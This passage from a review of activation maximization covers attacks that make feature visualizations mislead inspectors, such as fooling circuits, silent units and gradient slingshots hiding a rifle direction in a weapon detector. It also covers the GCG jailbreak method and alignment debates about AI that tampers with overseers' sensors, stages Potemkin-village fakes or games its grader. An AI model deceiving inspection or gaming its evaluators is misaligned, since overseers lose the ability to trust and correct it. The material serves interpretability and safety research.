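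Accentuated images for a class passed the path check of Geirhos and colleagues. On average, their activity was closer to that of natural photographs of the class than the photographs' activity was to each other's, and the researchers call the images "supernatural". Part of this comes from the penalty, which encourages natural activity in one early layer, but it did not directly constrain the later layers. With $\lambda = 0$, the images became more like ordinary feature visualizations and left the natural paths. With a very large $\lambda$, they hardly changed from the starting photograph. Intermediate values increased the class's activation along paths like those of natural photographs.

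An image can pass the check and still be an untrustworthy explanation. Accentuating the "school bus" output on a photograph of an iguana adds school-bus features to the animal, even though the network had detected none there. The method therefore needs a separate map of which regions mattered in the original photograph. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, where every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass the check but mislead the viewer about what the unit detects.

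### Changing the maximum and little else

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which a unit's maximized image has nothing to do with its responses to photographs. Their "fooling circuit" combines an existing unit that responds to feathers, with activity $y$, and one that responds to donuts, with activity $x$. An added classifier outputs $z = 1$ if the network's input is a photograph and $z = 0$ if it comes from any stage of a visualization search. The new unit computes

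$$A = \max(0,\; x - kz) + \max(0,\; y + kz - k)$$

where $k$ is a constant at least as large as $x$ and $y$ ever get. Take $k = 100$, and an input with $x = 3$ and $y = 8$. If it is a photograph, the first term is max(0, −97) = 0 and the second is 8, so the unit reports feathers. If it comes from a search, the first term is 3 and the second is max(0, −92) = 0, so the unit reports donuts, and the gradient leads toward more donut.

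The trick works because maximizing images are easy to tell apart from photographs. The added classifier was right 99.49% of the time on images it had not trained on. Adding a circuit to every class output of Inception-V1 made it possible to shuffle the classes' maximizing images arbitrarily, or to make a unit's maximizing image show the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

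Another version needs no classifier. It adds "silent units", detectors that stay at exactly zero on all the natural images and switch on only when activity exceeds anything those images cause, as it does for maximized images. In a ResNet-50 with silent units, all 512 units of one layer gave nearly the same picture, while accuracy on photographs did not change. Robust training made this harder but didn't prevent it. In a robust ResNet-50, the activations from maximized images and from photographs were closer together, and for some units a photograph was the stronger stimulus. The added detectors therefore had to respond to a few natural images, and accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%.

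Someone who inspected the design of these networks could spot the extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, left the design alone and only adjusted the existing weights. Their method relies on knowing roughly where a visualization search begins. They pick a target image $q^t$ and retrain the network so that, in a corridor of inputs between the usual starting points and the target, the unit's gradient at every input $q$ is $\gamma(q^t - q)$, which points straight at the target. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\varepsilon$ then gives

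$$q_{i+1} = (1 - \varepsilon\gamma)\,q_i + \varepsilon\gamma\, q^t$$

The distance to the target shrinks by the same factor at each step. If $\varepsilon\gamma = 0.1$, for example, 0.5% of the original distance is left after 50 steps. Photographs lie outside the corridor, and a second term in the training loss keeps the network's activity on them near its old values.

The guarantee holds for plain gradient ascent, but the method also worked, less exactly, against searches that use random transformations. Bareeva and colleagues altered the "wolf spider" output of a ResNet-50 so that its maximizing image took on the eyes and spotted fur of the target, a Dalmatian, and the green of the tennis ball in its mouth. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the output still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. A stronger alteration brought the image only slightly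 closer to the target and lowered accuracy to 71.5%. Among 16 smaller classifiers, the attack lowered accuracy by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest and 2 to 5 in the widest.

They also set up a weapon detector, built on CLIP, that had learned from mislabeled data that assault rifles are not weapons. Maximizing the network's internal direction for assault rifles would normally produce a picture of a rifle, and an inspector could then notice that this direction pushes the detector toward "no weapon". After they altered the network, maximizing the direction produced a picture of a gentoo penguin. The direction still detected rifles as well as before, and the detector's accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

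Looking at photographs exposed this alteration. The photographs that most excited the rifle direction were still of rifles, and none of the top 100 showed a penguin. The top photographs for the wolf spider output were unchanged except that a Dalmatian now ranked first, so the retraining had slightly affected ordinary behavior. Photographs can also mislead. Bareeva and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues report that Geraldin Nanfack and colleagues retrained networks to change which natural images excite a unit most while leaving its synthetic picture unchanged. Nanfack and colleagues later retrained networks to change the synthetic pictures while preserving performance on the main task. Bareeva and colleagues object that this later method does nothing explicit to preserve the network's internal activity, so it might change what the unit does as well as its synthetic picture.

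All these alterations require someone who can edit the network, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything so misleading. They show that a unit's maximizing image can be almost completely unrelated to how the unit responds to photographs.

### What a maximum proves about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues then proved a limit that holds whether or not anyone tampers with the network. They model a unit as a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a perfect search finds the inputs where $f$ is lowest and highest, and a person is given those inputs and their values, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. The person otherwise knows only what broad kind of function $f$ is, and may use any method to make a prediction $p(x)$ for every other input.

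One method needs no thought. Guessing the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every input is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no method can promise better. For every $f$ and every method, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind, with the same lowest and highest points and the same values there, for which

$$\max_x\,|f'(x) - p(x)| \ge \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

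Two units can have identical visualizations and still respond very differently to other inputs. Suppose each unit takes a single input between 0 and 1. Unit A's output rises slowly from 0 to 0.1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then quickly to 1. Unit B's output rises quickly to 0.9 by the halfway point, then slowly to 1. Both have a minimum output of 0 at input 0 and a maximum of 1 at input 1, so visualizing these extremes gives the same results for both. At input 0.5, A outputs 0.1 and B outputs 0.9, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. Making the slow stretches flatter pushes that error toward 0.5, half the output range. Even a prediction of only whether the output at 0.5 is closer to the maximum or the minimum would be wrong for one of the units.

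The theorem covers neural networks, including those trained to minimize their average error, as well as functions made of straight pieces and functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, which curve upward like a bowl, the unavoidable error is still at least a quarter of the range. Certainty is possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input. Knowing that a function cannot change steeply can also help. The argument extends to the photographs that most excite a unit, since many different functions can share those too.

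The 82% accuracy in the first human experiment is compatible with the theorem, which only concerns what a maximizing image can guarantee. The way people interpret images may happen to work for units in a network trained on photographs and fail for other functions with the same maxima. The experiments are good evidence that GoogLeNet's units are far from the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training on realistic data usually produces such well-behaved units, though they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce. Without an independent reason to expect a unit to be well-behaved, its maximizing image is weak evidence of what it detects.

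### Sorting with a unit and maximizing it

High accuracy on ordinary images doesn't prove that a probe has learned the intended concept either. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes to find directions for 148 concepts, such as dog and car, in a ResNet-50. For each concept, they collected images that the probe had flagged but that did not contain the concept. For "horse", these might be empty meadows. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other images without the concept, so none of its training images contained the concept. On average, the second probes still recognized the concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

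The two directions for a concept were also alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore comes from things that accompany the concept. This does little harm on photographs, because the horse and the meadow usually appear together, but a search that maximizes the "horse" direction can produce the meadow without the horse.

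A maximized image can reveal such a mistake, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend visualizing concept directions instead of trusting their accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues likewise suggest using visualizations, together with photographs, to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. A unit needs further testing whether its picture is strange or recognizable, since the rifle direction produced a recognizable penguin.

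Whether a strange maximizing image matters depends on how the unit will be used. In the ResNet-50 with silent units, 512 units have nearly the same irrelevant maximizing image, but the network classifies photographs exactly as well as before, so these images are no reason to stop using it to sort photographs. But optimizing a unit means searching for inputs that raise its activation, and a hard enough search will reach inputs unlike photographs. Sorting photographs by the activation of the altered feather unit finds feathers, while maximizing that unit produces a donut. Tampering makes this gap easier to see, but even in the unaltered Inception-V1 the search ends at images that most layers process differently from photographs. Good results on photographs can therefore justify using a unit to sort them, but a plan to maximize the unit needs evidence about the inputs the search will reach.

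## The analogy to human values and the dispute over faces, 2008 to 2024

When Erhan and colleagues named activation maximization in 2009, people working on AI alignment were already arguing about what maximizing a learned concept would produce, and their standard example also involved faces. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, an American computer scientist, proposed building superintelligent machines in two stages. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then wire what those machines had learned into more powerful machines as basic values, so that human happiness rewarded the powerful machines and unhappiness punished them.

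Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, objected that such a machine would fill everything within its reach with tiny molecular smiling faces. The training pictures fit both "happy person" and "anything shaped like a smile", and none of them shows a molecular smile, so they do not determine which category the machine has learned. A machine that can rearrange matter will make whatever scores highest, and smile-shaped molecules are easier to make than happy people. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognize expressions better than people do, and no person would mistake a microscopic smile for a happy human being.

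Hibbard assumed in his reply that a recognizer that is accurate on ordinary cases stays accurate at its maximum, but the fooling images of 2014 showed that ordinary classifiers do not. A better reply would have been that the recognizer could be robust, since maximizing a robust classifier gives recognizable pictures. Yudkowsky was wrong about the details, because the maximum of an ordinary classifier usually looks like static rather than a simplified smile. But some fooling images consisted of one distinctive part repeated many times, which is closer to what he described.

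Yudkowsky also underestimated how much networks could learn. In a 2008 essay he mocked the idea of training a neural network on winning and losing chess games so that it could produce winning ones. A later critic pointed out that this is roughly how AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learns from games against itself. AlphaZero searches hard for moves that its network rates highly, but the rules of chess determine who won, so training keeps correcting the network's errors, whereas nobody has a comparable test for human values.

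### From trees to human values

If a network already contained an accurate concept of human values, designers would only have to find it. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, gave this idea its best-known form. Many networks trained only to predict their data have a neuron, a channel or a direction that responds to trees. A simulation of every molecule in a forest, by contrast, would contain trees but have nothing that corresponds to "tree". Similarly, a simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so in a sense it would contain their values, but nobody could point to where.

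Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about an object that still matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no noticeable difference a mile away, but the fact that it is a tree does. A network with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so it learns the summary. Wentworth argues that "human" should be a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. Wentworth therefore gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values, which would be a value feature in the sense used here.

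Researchers could then use the first system in two ways. They could look for the value feature directly and make it the target, though Wentworth doubted that they would recognize it, since nobody knows what kind of mathematical object human values are. Or they could train a second system on human feedback while giving it access to the first. Feedback is only a proxy for what people want, and a system that models the feedback process too well will learn to exploit it. The feedback would therefore have to be good enough to pick out the value feature but too noisy for the system to learn to model the feedback process itself, and there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions. Wentworth put this approach's chance of success at 10 to 20% if the first system contains the value feature, and at about 10% overall.

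One commenter accepted that a network might well have neurons that roughly track human values, but argued that enough optimization of them would produce the equivalent of a universe covered in tiny smiley faces. In the training data, human values correlate with dopamine levels, the curve of people's lips, presses of a reward button and perhaps money in the bank, so a unit that tracks values on such data could be tracking any mixture of these. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues later measured a version of this problem in an image classifier, where much of a probe's accuracy came from things that merely accompany the concept.

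Another commenter predicted that two networks trained on different data would classify ordinary trees the same way but differ on logs, saplings, petrified trees and sparkly plastic Christmas trees. These differences matter little for sorting photographs, but nothing keeps a search for the highest score among ordinary trees. A third objection was that a good predictor will also represent what various groups of people say about values. Feedback consists of what people say, so training on it would probably select one of those concepts. The evidence from trees therefore supports the claim that a value feature exists much more strongly than it supports the claim that anyone could safely maximize it.

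### Faces without missing noses

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, meaning that if a description of what people want omits even one component, the best outcome by that description may be worthless. A description that omitted boredom, for instance, might be best satisfied by one perfect moment repeated forever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that this shows only what happens when someone sets a component to zero, and is little evidence about small errors. Human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, but networks that learn faces from data don't leave out the nose. Grace showed eight unselected faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist, and all looked normal, though she had once seen a face there made of neon green goo. An adult writing down human values from memory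 might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace guessed that writing values down from memory was closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after the method changed.

Grace added that human values aren't a single point. People differ from each other, and one person might reach different conclusions after thinking for longer, so an AI could differ somewhat from its makers and still be no worse than another human. The question is whether the distance between learned and human values, which she calls $d$, is small enough. She expects more data to shrink it, except in a system that hides a different goal during training, where $d$ could be almost anything.

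Several of Grace's critics objected that the worry had always been that an advanced AI wouldn't care about human values, not that it would fail to understand them. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who took Grace's side, replied that designers have to give a system its values before it becomes more capable than they are, so they need an accurate model of those values by then. He argued that deep learning has made this look much more achievable than it did in 2009.

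### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, responded on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He explained that networks can certainly learn what a face is, but the input they score as most face-like isn't much like a human face.

Which image is most face-like depends on which part of the system is used to score the images. The website used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell those pictures from real photographs. One commenter suggested taking the most probable input to the generator, which means setting all its random numbers to zero, and showed that a GAN called StyleGAN2-ADA produces a normal face from that input.

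Others answered that Soares must have meant the discriminator, or a classifier's face logit, since that part scores how face-like an image is. The most probable output is also usually not what people want. According to a language model, the most probable essay of a given length may be one word repeated throughout. Someone who wants an excellent essay needs to know which essay scores highest for quality, and the score has to be accurate.

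People in the thread predicted that maximizing a discriminator would give something at least as strange as DeepDream, but nobody reported trying it. The work on other networks mostly supports Soares. Searches over ordinary classifiers return static unless something restricts them, and even the restricted images get their high scores by activating the network differently than photographs do. The best evidence against a general rule that maxima look strange comes from robust classifiers and from brains. When Bladon and Bent later searched a model of the brain's face area, the result was exaggerated but still recognizably a face, whereas one commenter had expected an image optimized for a person's face-detecting circuitry to look monstrous. How strange the maximum looks evidently depends on the network, so Soares's point holds as a warning about the networks people usually train.

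### Sampling instead of maximizing

Cannell's main reply was that the comparison misdescribes how image generators work. A diffusion model draws samples from a distribution of realistic images, with a second network steering it toward the requested kind, rather than searching for the most face-like image. More computing power makes the samples more realistic, and the process never approaches a monstrous face. Cannell thought that future AI systems could plan in the same way, by generating realistic courses of events and steering toward those that score well on a learned measure of outcomes.

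Such a planner would still sometimes fail, but in different ways. Cannell's example was a request for a picture of a happy person that returns a flawless picture of a corpse. The danger would be a generator so much better than its judge that the judge can't tell good plans from bad ones, and the remedy would be to keep retraining the judge as the generator improves. Cannell was also encouraged that networks surpassed people at recognizing images long before they could generate realistic ones, which suggests that judging plans may be easier than making them.

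Cannell went further and claimed that a network trained only to discriminate doesn't contain enough information to generate good images. This was already doubtful in 2022, because Santurkar and colleagues had generated recognizable pictures from a single robust classifier in 2019, and Fort and Whitaker have since done it with CLIP. Correcting the error strengthens Cannell's side of the argument, if anything, since networks that contain more information about what things look like should be harder to fool.

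Retraining the judge has a mixed record. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained digit classifiers on fooling images, the search kept finding new images that fooled the retrained networks. Robust training works much better, but it protects mainly against the kinds of change used in training and needs people to supply correct labels.

Cannell's critics concentrated on the labels. One argued that even if many perfect human labelers replaced the learned judge, a system optimized to satisfy them could still show them a Potemkin village, a fake that looks like the outcome they wanted. If the task is very hard, the fake may be easier to produce than the real thing. Cannell asked why the system would build fakes at all, and proposed testing it in simulations that would reveal deception. He also suggested a simpler goal than human values, which was to increase people's ability to do whatever they choose.

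### A face generator that has never seen a face

The same critic agreed that a generative model keeps images realistic, but argued that it does so by trading quality for typicality. Faces lose little quality because they are typical of the training photographs. The critic predicted that it would be very difficult or impossible to get good faces that aren't "weird and nightmarish" by using a classifier to steer a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except those with faces.

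A calculation with made-up numbers shows why this is plausible. Ideal steering multiplies the probability of each image by $e^{\beta a}$, as in the tilted distribution, where $a$ is the image's face score and $\beta$ is the steering strength. Suppose ordinary images score 0, masks and dolls score 8 and have a probability of one in a million, and adversarial images score 20 and have a probability of $10^{-30}$. Real faces score 10, and their probability is 1% in a model trained with faces and $10^{-12}$ in a model trained without them.

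| Kind of image | Trained with faces, $e^\beta = 10$ | Trained without faces, $e^\beta = 10$ | Trained without faces, $e^\beta = 1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | under 0.001% | 1% | under 0.001% |
| Masks and dolls | 0.0001% | 99% | under 0.001% |
| Real faces | over 99.99% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| Adversarial | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | over 99.99% |

The model trained with faces needs only gentle steering to produce them. The other model produces masks and dolls under gentle steering, and making real faces outnumber them takes far stronger steering than it takes to bring out the adversarial images. In this example, real faces never exceed 1% of the second model's images at any strength of steering.

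Nobody in the thread tested the prediction, and the nearest image experiments give mixed evidence. The generator that Nguyen and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs could also draw scrambled objects, so a prior can produce images somewhat beyond its training data. Robust classifiers and CLIP have produced recognizable objects without any trained generator, which is evidence against the strongest form of the prediction. If the judge makes few large errors, the prior doesn't have to encode what a face is. This case corresponds to removing the adversarial row from the table, after which strong steering yields real faces.

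In all these experiments, the judge had been trained on many examples of the target concept. For human values, both the prior and the judge would lack examples of good outcomes that nobody has experienced yet.

### Errors that a maximizer finds

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, two alignment researchers, wrote a reply to Grace that separated two kinds of small difference. Let $U(s)$ be how good an outcome $s$ really is, and let $U'(s)$ be the learned version. If the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, then maximizing $U'$ is nearly as good as maximizing $U$. Call the best outcome by the true standard $s^*$ and the best by the learned standard $s'$. Then

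$$U(s') \ge U'(s') - \varepsilon \ge U'(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the difference, and the middle step uses the fact that $s'$ has the highest learned score. The loss is at most $2\varepsilon$, so in this sense Grace is right that small errors do little harm.

But the errors that Jenner and Treutlein expect are small only on average. Suppose real outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, and the learned score is within 0.01 of the truth except for one worthless outcome in a million, which it scores at 100. The average error is still about 0.01, yet a maximizer will choose the worthless outcome. Their example is an AI that tampers with every sensor its overseers rely on, so that everything looks fine. A reward based on human judgments could be right in nearly all normal situations and still give the tampering the highest score. Nearly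 all of Grace's examples, such as an AI with a slightly different idea of justice, are errors of the harmless kind, since people with different ideas of justice would all object to the tampering if they knew about it.

Jenner and Treutlein also argued that a face generator can't be evidence about superhuman performance. It shows that a network can produce more examples of something that already exists in large numbers, and there are no examples of superhuman plans to copy. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to optimize against a judge, but current judges become unreliable under that optimization. Jenner and Treutlein left open whether the analogy could be extended in some other way.

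Ege Erdil of Epoch, a group that forecasts AI progress, discussed Grace's post with Ronny Fernandez, who had found this part of it the most convincing. Erdil asked whether anyone would connect the face generator's idea of a face to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. One ruined face in a million does no harm and shows the developers what to fix, but if a single decision can be catastrophic, good performance on average doesn't limit the damage. Fernandez came to see another difference, which is that people can judge almost perfectly whether a picture shows a face but can't reliably judge whether a plan serves human values. A network trained on their judgments of plans would therefore learn what looks good to them.

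Erdil and Fernandez also tried to define Grace's $d$. Fernandez suggested comparing how much you would value a universe completely controlled by your own values with how much you would value one completely controlled by someone else's. By that measure, both expected $d$ to be very large even between the two of them. This is awkward for Grace's argument, but it also suggests that the measure reflects total control by one set of values more than AI itself. Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace was, and Fernandez put the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at 60 to 70% or higher, so neither man's view of the analogy simply followed from how pessimistic he was.

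In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that if most possible arrangements of matter are worthless, extreme optimization for a slightly wrong goal could easily produce a worthless one, but that this does not conclusively prove the goal must be exactly right. Results from image classifiers fit that caution, since robust classifiers are far from perfect and the images that maximize their outputs are still recognizable.

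### Caring about diamonds and caring about the score

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought that both sides were trying to repair a design nobody should use. In many alignment proposals, one part of an AI, the actor, searches for plans, and another part, the grader, scores them. If training succeeds, the actor looks for plans with the highest possible score, which means looking for plans that the grader scores too highly, whatever the grader was meant to measure.

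In Turner's parable, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. She can make him care about working hard, or about what she would evaluate as working hard. The two possible boys behave alike at first. As the second boy gets smarter, he studies his mother's judgment and finds that scribbling certain marks on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees would raise her rating to 10 million, from the usual 8 or 9. The first boy, who cares about working hard, has no reason to look for such a trick. When he notices that his friends' talk about a video game will make him daydream in math class, he finds an excuse to walk away, without ranking every possible plan and choosing the one with the highest score.

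Turner doesn't think this is just a matter of using a more accurate proxy. In his example, two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an AI that wants high evaluations of its diamond-making plans would not. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. His objection doesn't cover rewards given during training, which shape a system without necessarily becoming its goal, or a person who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun.

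If Turner is right, the fooling images result from searching all images for whatever scores highest, and a system could have a good concept of a dog and act on it without ever running that search.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, objected that human brains choose what to do in more or less this way, by optimizing the output of something that evaluates plans. He didn't think it was feasible to build a general AI that works differently, and he expected Turner's alternative to turn out to be the same thing under another name. Turner answered that using an evaluation to choose is different from wanting a high evaluation. He claimed it was a physical fact that the brain has no test that would reject every adversarial plan. If someone searched all plans for the one their own values rate highest, the result would probably be garbage, such as lying on the floor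 twitching.

One commenter offered a middle position, in which the brain has a generative model of plausible plans and steers it by judging whether each plan would work, much as classifier guidance steers a diffusion model. Without the generative model, choosing the highest-rated plan would give nonsense. One reply was that this is still a grader that checks typicality among other things. Another was that a good measure of typicality is itself hard to get.

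Another commenter then tried to show that the two descriptions are mathematically the same. If a system picks a distribution of plans that has a high average score and stays close to its prior, the best choice is the tilted distribution, so sampling from it also solves a maximization problem. The argument holds, but it maximizes over whole distributions, not single plans. The difference matters if you want GPT-3, an early large language model, to write a 600-token essay praising a company. Sampling should give a reasonable essay, whereas searching for the most probable 600-token sequence would probably give something like "good good good" to the end.

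### Keeping a prior and reaching something new

Almost everyone in these exchanges agreed that a prior can keep a search away from nonsense. They disagreed about whether it can do so while still allowing plans much better than any people have thought of. Cannell's main critic thought that most good futures would look strange to us, so a penalty on strangeness rules them out along with the bad ones. Erdil added that a system that only imitates human actions will make human mistakes and never find a plan that no human would have found.

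Cannell replied that the prior needn't come from human behavior. A system could learn how the world works, use that knowledge to generate courses of events, and retrain on them, gradually becoming capable of things nobody has done. He pointed out that people have little trouble planning for strange futures. He conceded that the retraining pulls the prior toward whatever the judge scores highly, but thought that designers could adjust for this. He also conceded that giving the judge more weight in a diffusion planner produces plans that score higher and are less realistic. These concessions cover much of what worried his critics, because a prior that drifts toward the judge gives less and less protection against the judge's errors.

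A quantilizer that picks at random from the best one in a million human plans guarantees only that the expected overestimate is at most a million times the average error. Erdil noted a further weakness, which is that a human might try to "build a machine that maximizes expected utility," so a distribution of human actions already includes that plan.

### Whether an aligned agent has to maximize

The other disagreement is about whether a capable system has to search this hard, which Grace doubts. No physical system can fully maximize anything, because the calculation is too large. She imagines useful machines made of something like a vast set of reflexes, which could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it. If strong maximizers tend to do damage that their owners didn't ask for, buyers have a reason to prefer milder systems.

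Jenner and Treutlein accept this for tasks like driving a car. But they argue that any system that reliably achieves a goal humanity currently can't must, almost by definition, find a new method, and that most new methods include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They expect people to keep asking for harder things.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, objected to Turner that an AI that doesn't maximize might lose to one that does. Turner thought the maximizer would be at a disadvantage, because it wastes effort defending its evaluations against inputs that its own search is looking for, while a sensible agent would close off those parts of the search. Dai answered that people already behave like Turner's sensible agents and still fall for scams, cults and crazy ideologies, some of which they invent while sincerely trying to answer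 hard questions. He added that an AI that does as much thinking as a whole society might find at least as many dangerous ideas. Turner had at first blamed such cases mostly on people who craft ideas to win over victims, but after Dai's point about sincere believers he agreed that dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed. He didn't think this affected his main argument, that a system built to maximize a grader's score will fail.

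Turner offered no general method for getting the benefits of search without its risks, and said that an agent with bad values would be deadly even if it never tried to fool a grader. A later critic found his arguments persuasive for systems trained like ChatGPT, but suspected that Turner and Yudkowsky had very different amounts of optimization in mind.

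## Maximizing units in language models, 2018 to 2026

Almost all the evidence in the dispute over faces came from images, but the value features researchers have since proposed are in language models. Researchers have been maximizing units in language models since at least 2018, and this has been harder with text than with images.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, an early language model from Google, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens and turns each one into a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced by a different token. If the gradient shows that the embedding of "dog" should move a little in some direction, the new position almost never matches the embedding of another token. Trying every text is also impossible, since there are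 about $7 \times 10^{44}$ sequences of ten BERT tokens.

### Optimizing word vectors

The simplest approach optimizes the embeddings as if they were pixels, then looks up the nearest words. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, using a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. The optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, and those words activated the neurons less than the best phrases in the captions did.

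One method optimizes a mixture of words at each position. A softmax keeps the shares positive and makes them add up to 1, but the search can still settle on something like 60% "dog" and 40% "lamp", a kind of input absent from the model's training. The Gumbel-softmax trick adds random noise to the logarithms of the shares, divides by a temperature, and applies softmax again. Without the noise, a temperature of 1 leaves the mixture at 60 to 40, and a temperature of 0.1 sharpens it to about 98 to 2. Lowering the temperature gradually pushes the search toward a single word.

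This method beat the best caption phrases in all four sets of units tested. In the seven published examples, the activation was 16 to 43% higher. For one neuron, the best caption phrase was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", and the optimized phrase was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with a misspelling from the model's own vocabulary. The optimized phrase is ungrammatical, but most of its words are about food. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the captions indicated only horse racing, while the optimized phrase also included motorcycles.

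The method did not work on larger models. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) adapted feature visualization to BERT in *What does BERT dream of?*, but *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes the attempt as unsuccessful and notes that the token nearest to an optimized vector may activate the unit only weakly.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the result be a word. They searched, without any regularizer, for the input vector that most activated each of 924 BERT neurons. The average activation was 42.5, about 33 times the 1.28 produced by the most activating real word. The vectors were only 1.3 times as long as ordinary embeddings, so their size does not explain the gap. Their average similarity to the closest word was 0.12, which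 is lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15) and much lower than that between "sofa" and "couch" (0.67).

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, but they concede that the optimized vectors may be adversarial, like images from a search without a regularizer. The adversarial explanation fits the image results well. No text can produce such a vector, so changing only the words cannot produce these activations.

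Baeumel and colleagues got more sensible results when they optimized for larger groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they selected the neurons that responded most to it and searched for a vector that raised the group's average activity. With groups of 10 neurons, the word closest to the vector was almost never the original word, but with 250 it was in up to 67% of cases. The gap between the vector and the real word also shrank, to a factor of 1.7 for 450 neurons. A vector that exploits the quirks of one neuron probably can't exploit those of hundreds at once.

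### Swapping one token at a time

The method that worked on larger models came from attacks on chatbots. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which finds strings of tokens that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. GCG tests only real tokens and uses the gradient to choose them.

A text can be written as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Backpropagation gives a gradient for every entry, including the zeros. If the current token at some position has a gradient of 0.5 and another token has 2.0, replacing the first with the second should raise the unit's activation by about 1.5. This estimate is crude because a swap is a large change and the gradient describes only small ones. GCG therefore uses it to shortlist a few hundred tokens per position, runs the model on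 a random sample of the shortlisted swaps, and keeps the best resulting text. It repeats this for many rounds.

Its results are usually gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words.

### Fluency as a prior

Thompson and colleagues added a penalty for unlikely text and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). Fluency here means how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens, the objective is

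$$t^* = \arg\max_t\,[\,a(t) - \lambda\,C(t)\,], \qquad C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token based on the ones before it. $C(t)$ is the cross-entropy, and $e^{C(t)}$ is the perplexity. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 40, the cross-entropy is 3.7 and the perplexity is 40. That is the average for 12-token excerpts from the training data of Pythia-12B, the model they studied. They treat a cross-entropy below 6 as ordinary text.

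The sum in $C(t)$ is the logarithm of the probability of the whole text, so the penalty serves the same purpose as the $-\log p(x)$ term in the image searches. Researchers had to train a stand-in for $p(x)$ for photographs, but a language model computes $p$ directly for any text. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia for both the unit and the prior.

The right $\lambda$ varies from unit to unit, so EPO keeps eight prompts, each with its own $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. In each round it makes 32 altered copies of every prompt by GCG-style swaps, then picks the best prompt for each $\lambda$ from all the copies. The search often gets stuck, so every 30 rounds EPO discards all but one prompt.

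One neuron in Pythia responds to phrases that introduce an example. Two of the prompts that EPO found for it show what $\lambda$ does:

- "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" has an activation of 7.3 and a cross-entropy of 3.5.
- "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" has an activation of 10.1 and a cross-entropy of 7.7.

With $\lambda = 0.1$ the second prompt wins, by 9.4 to 7.0. Above about 0.66 the first one wins.

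Prompts optimized with EPO also showed that the neuron responds to "ejemplo" and to the misspelling "exmaple", and that combining several cues, as in "ie for example", activates it more strongly. Similarly, extra copies of a feature raised the classifier's confidence in the fooling images of 2014. Activations above 5 nearly always came from phrases about examples, but unrelated prompts could reach values up to 5. For a neuron in an earlier layer, even the highest-scoring prompts showed no clear pattern.

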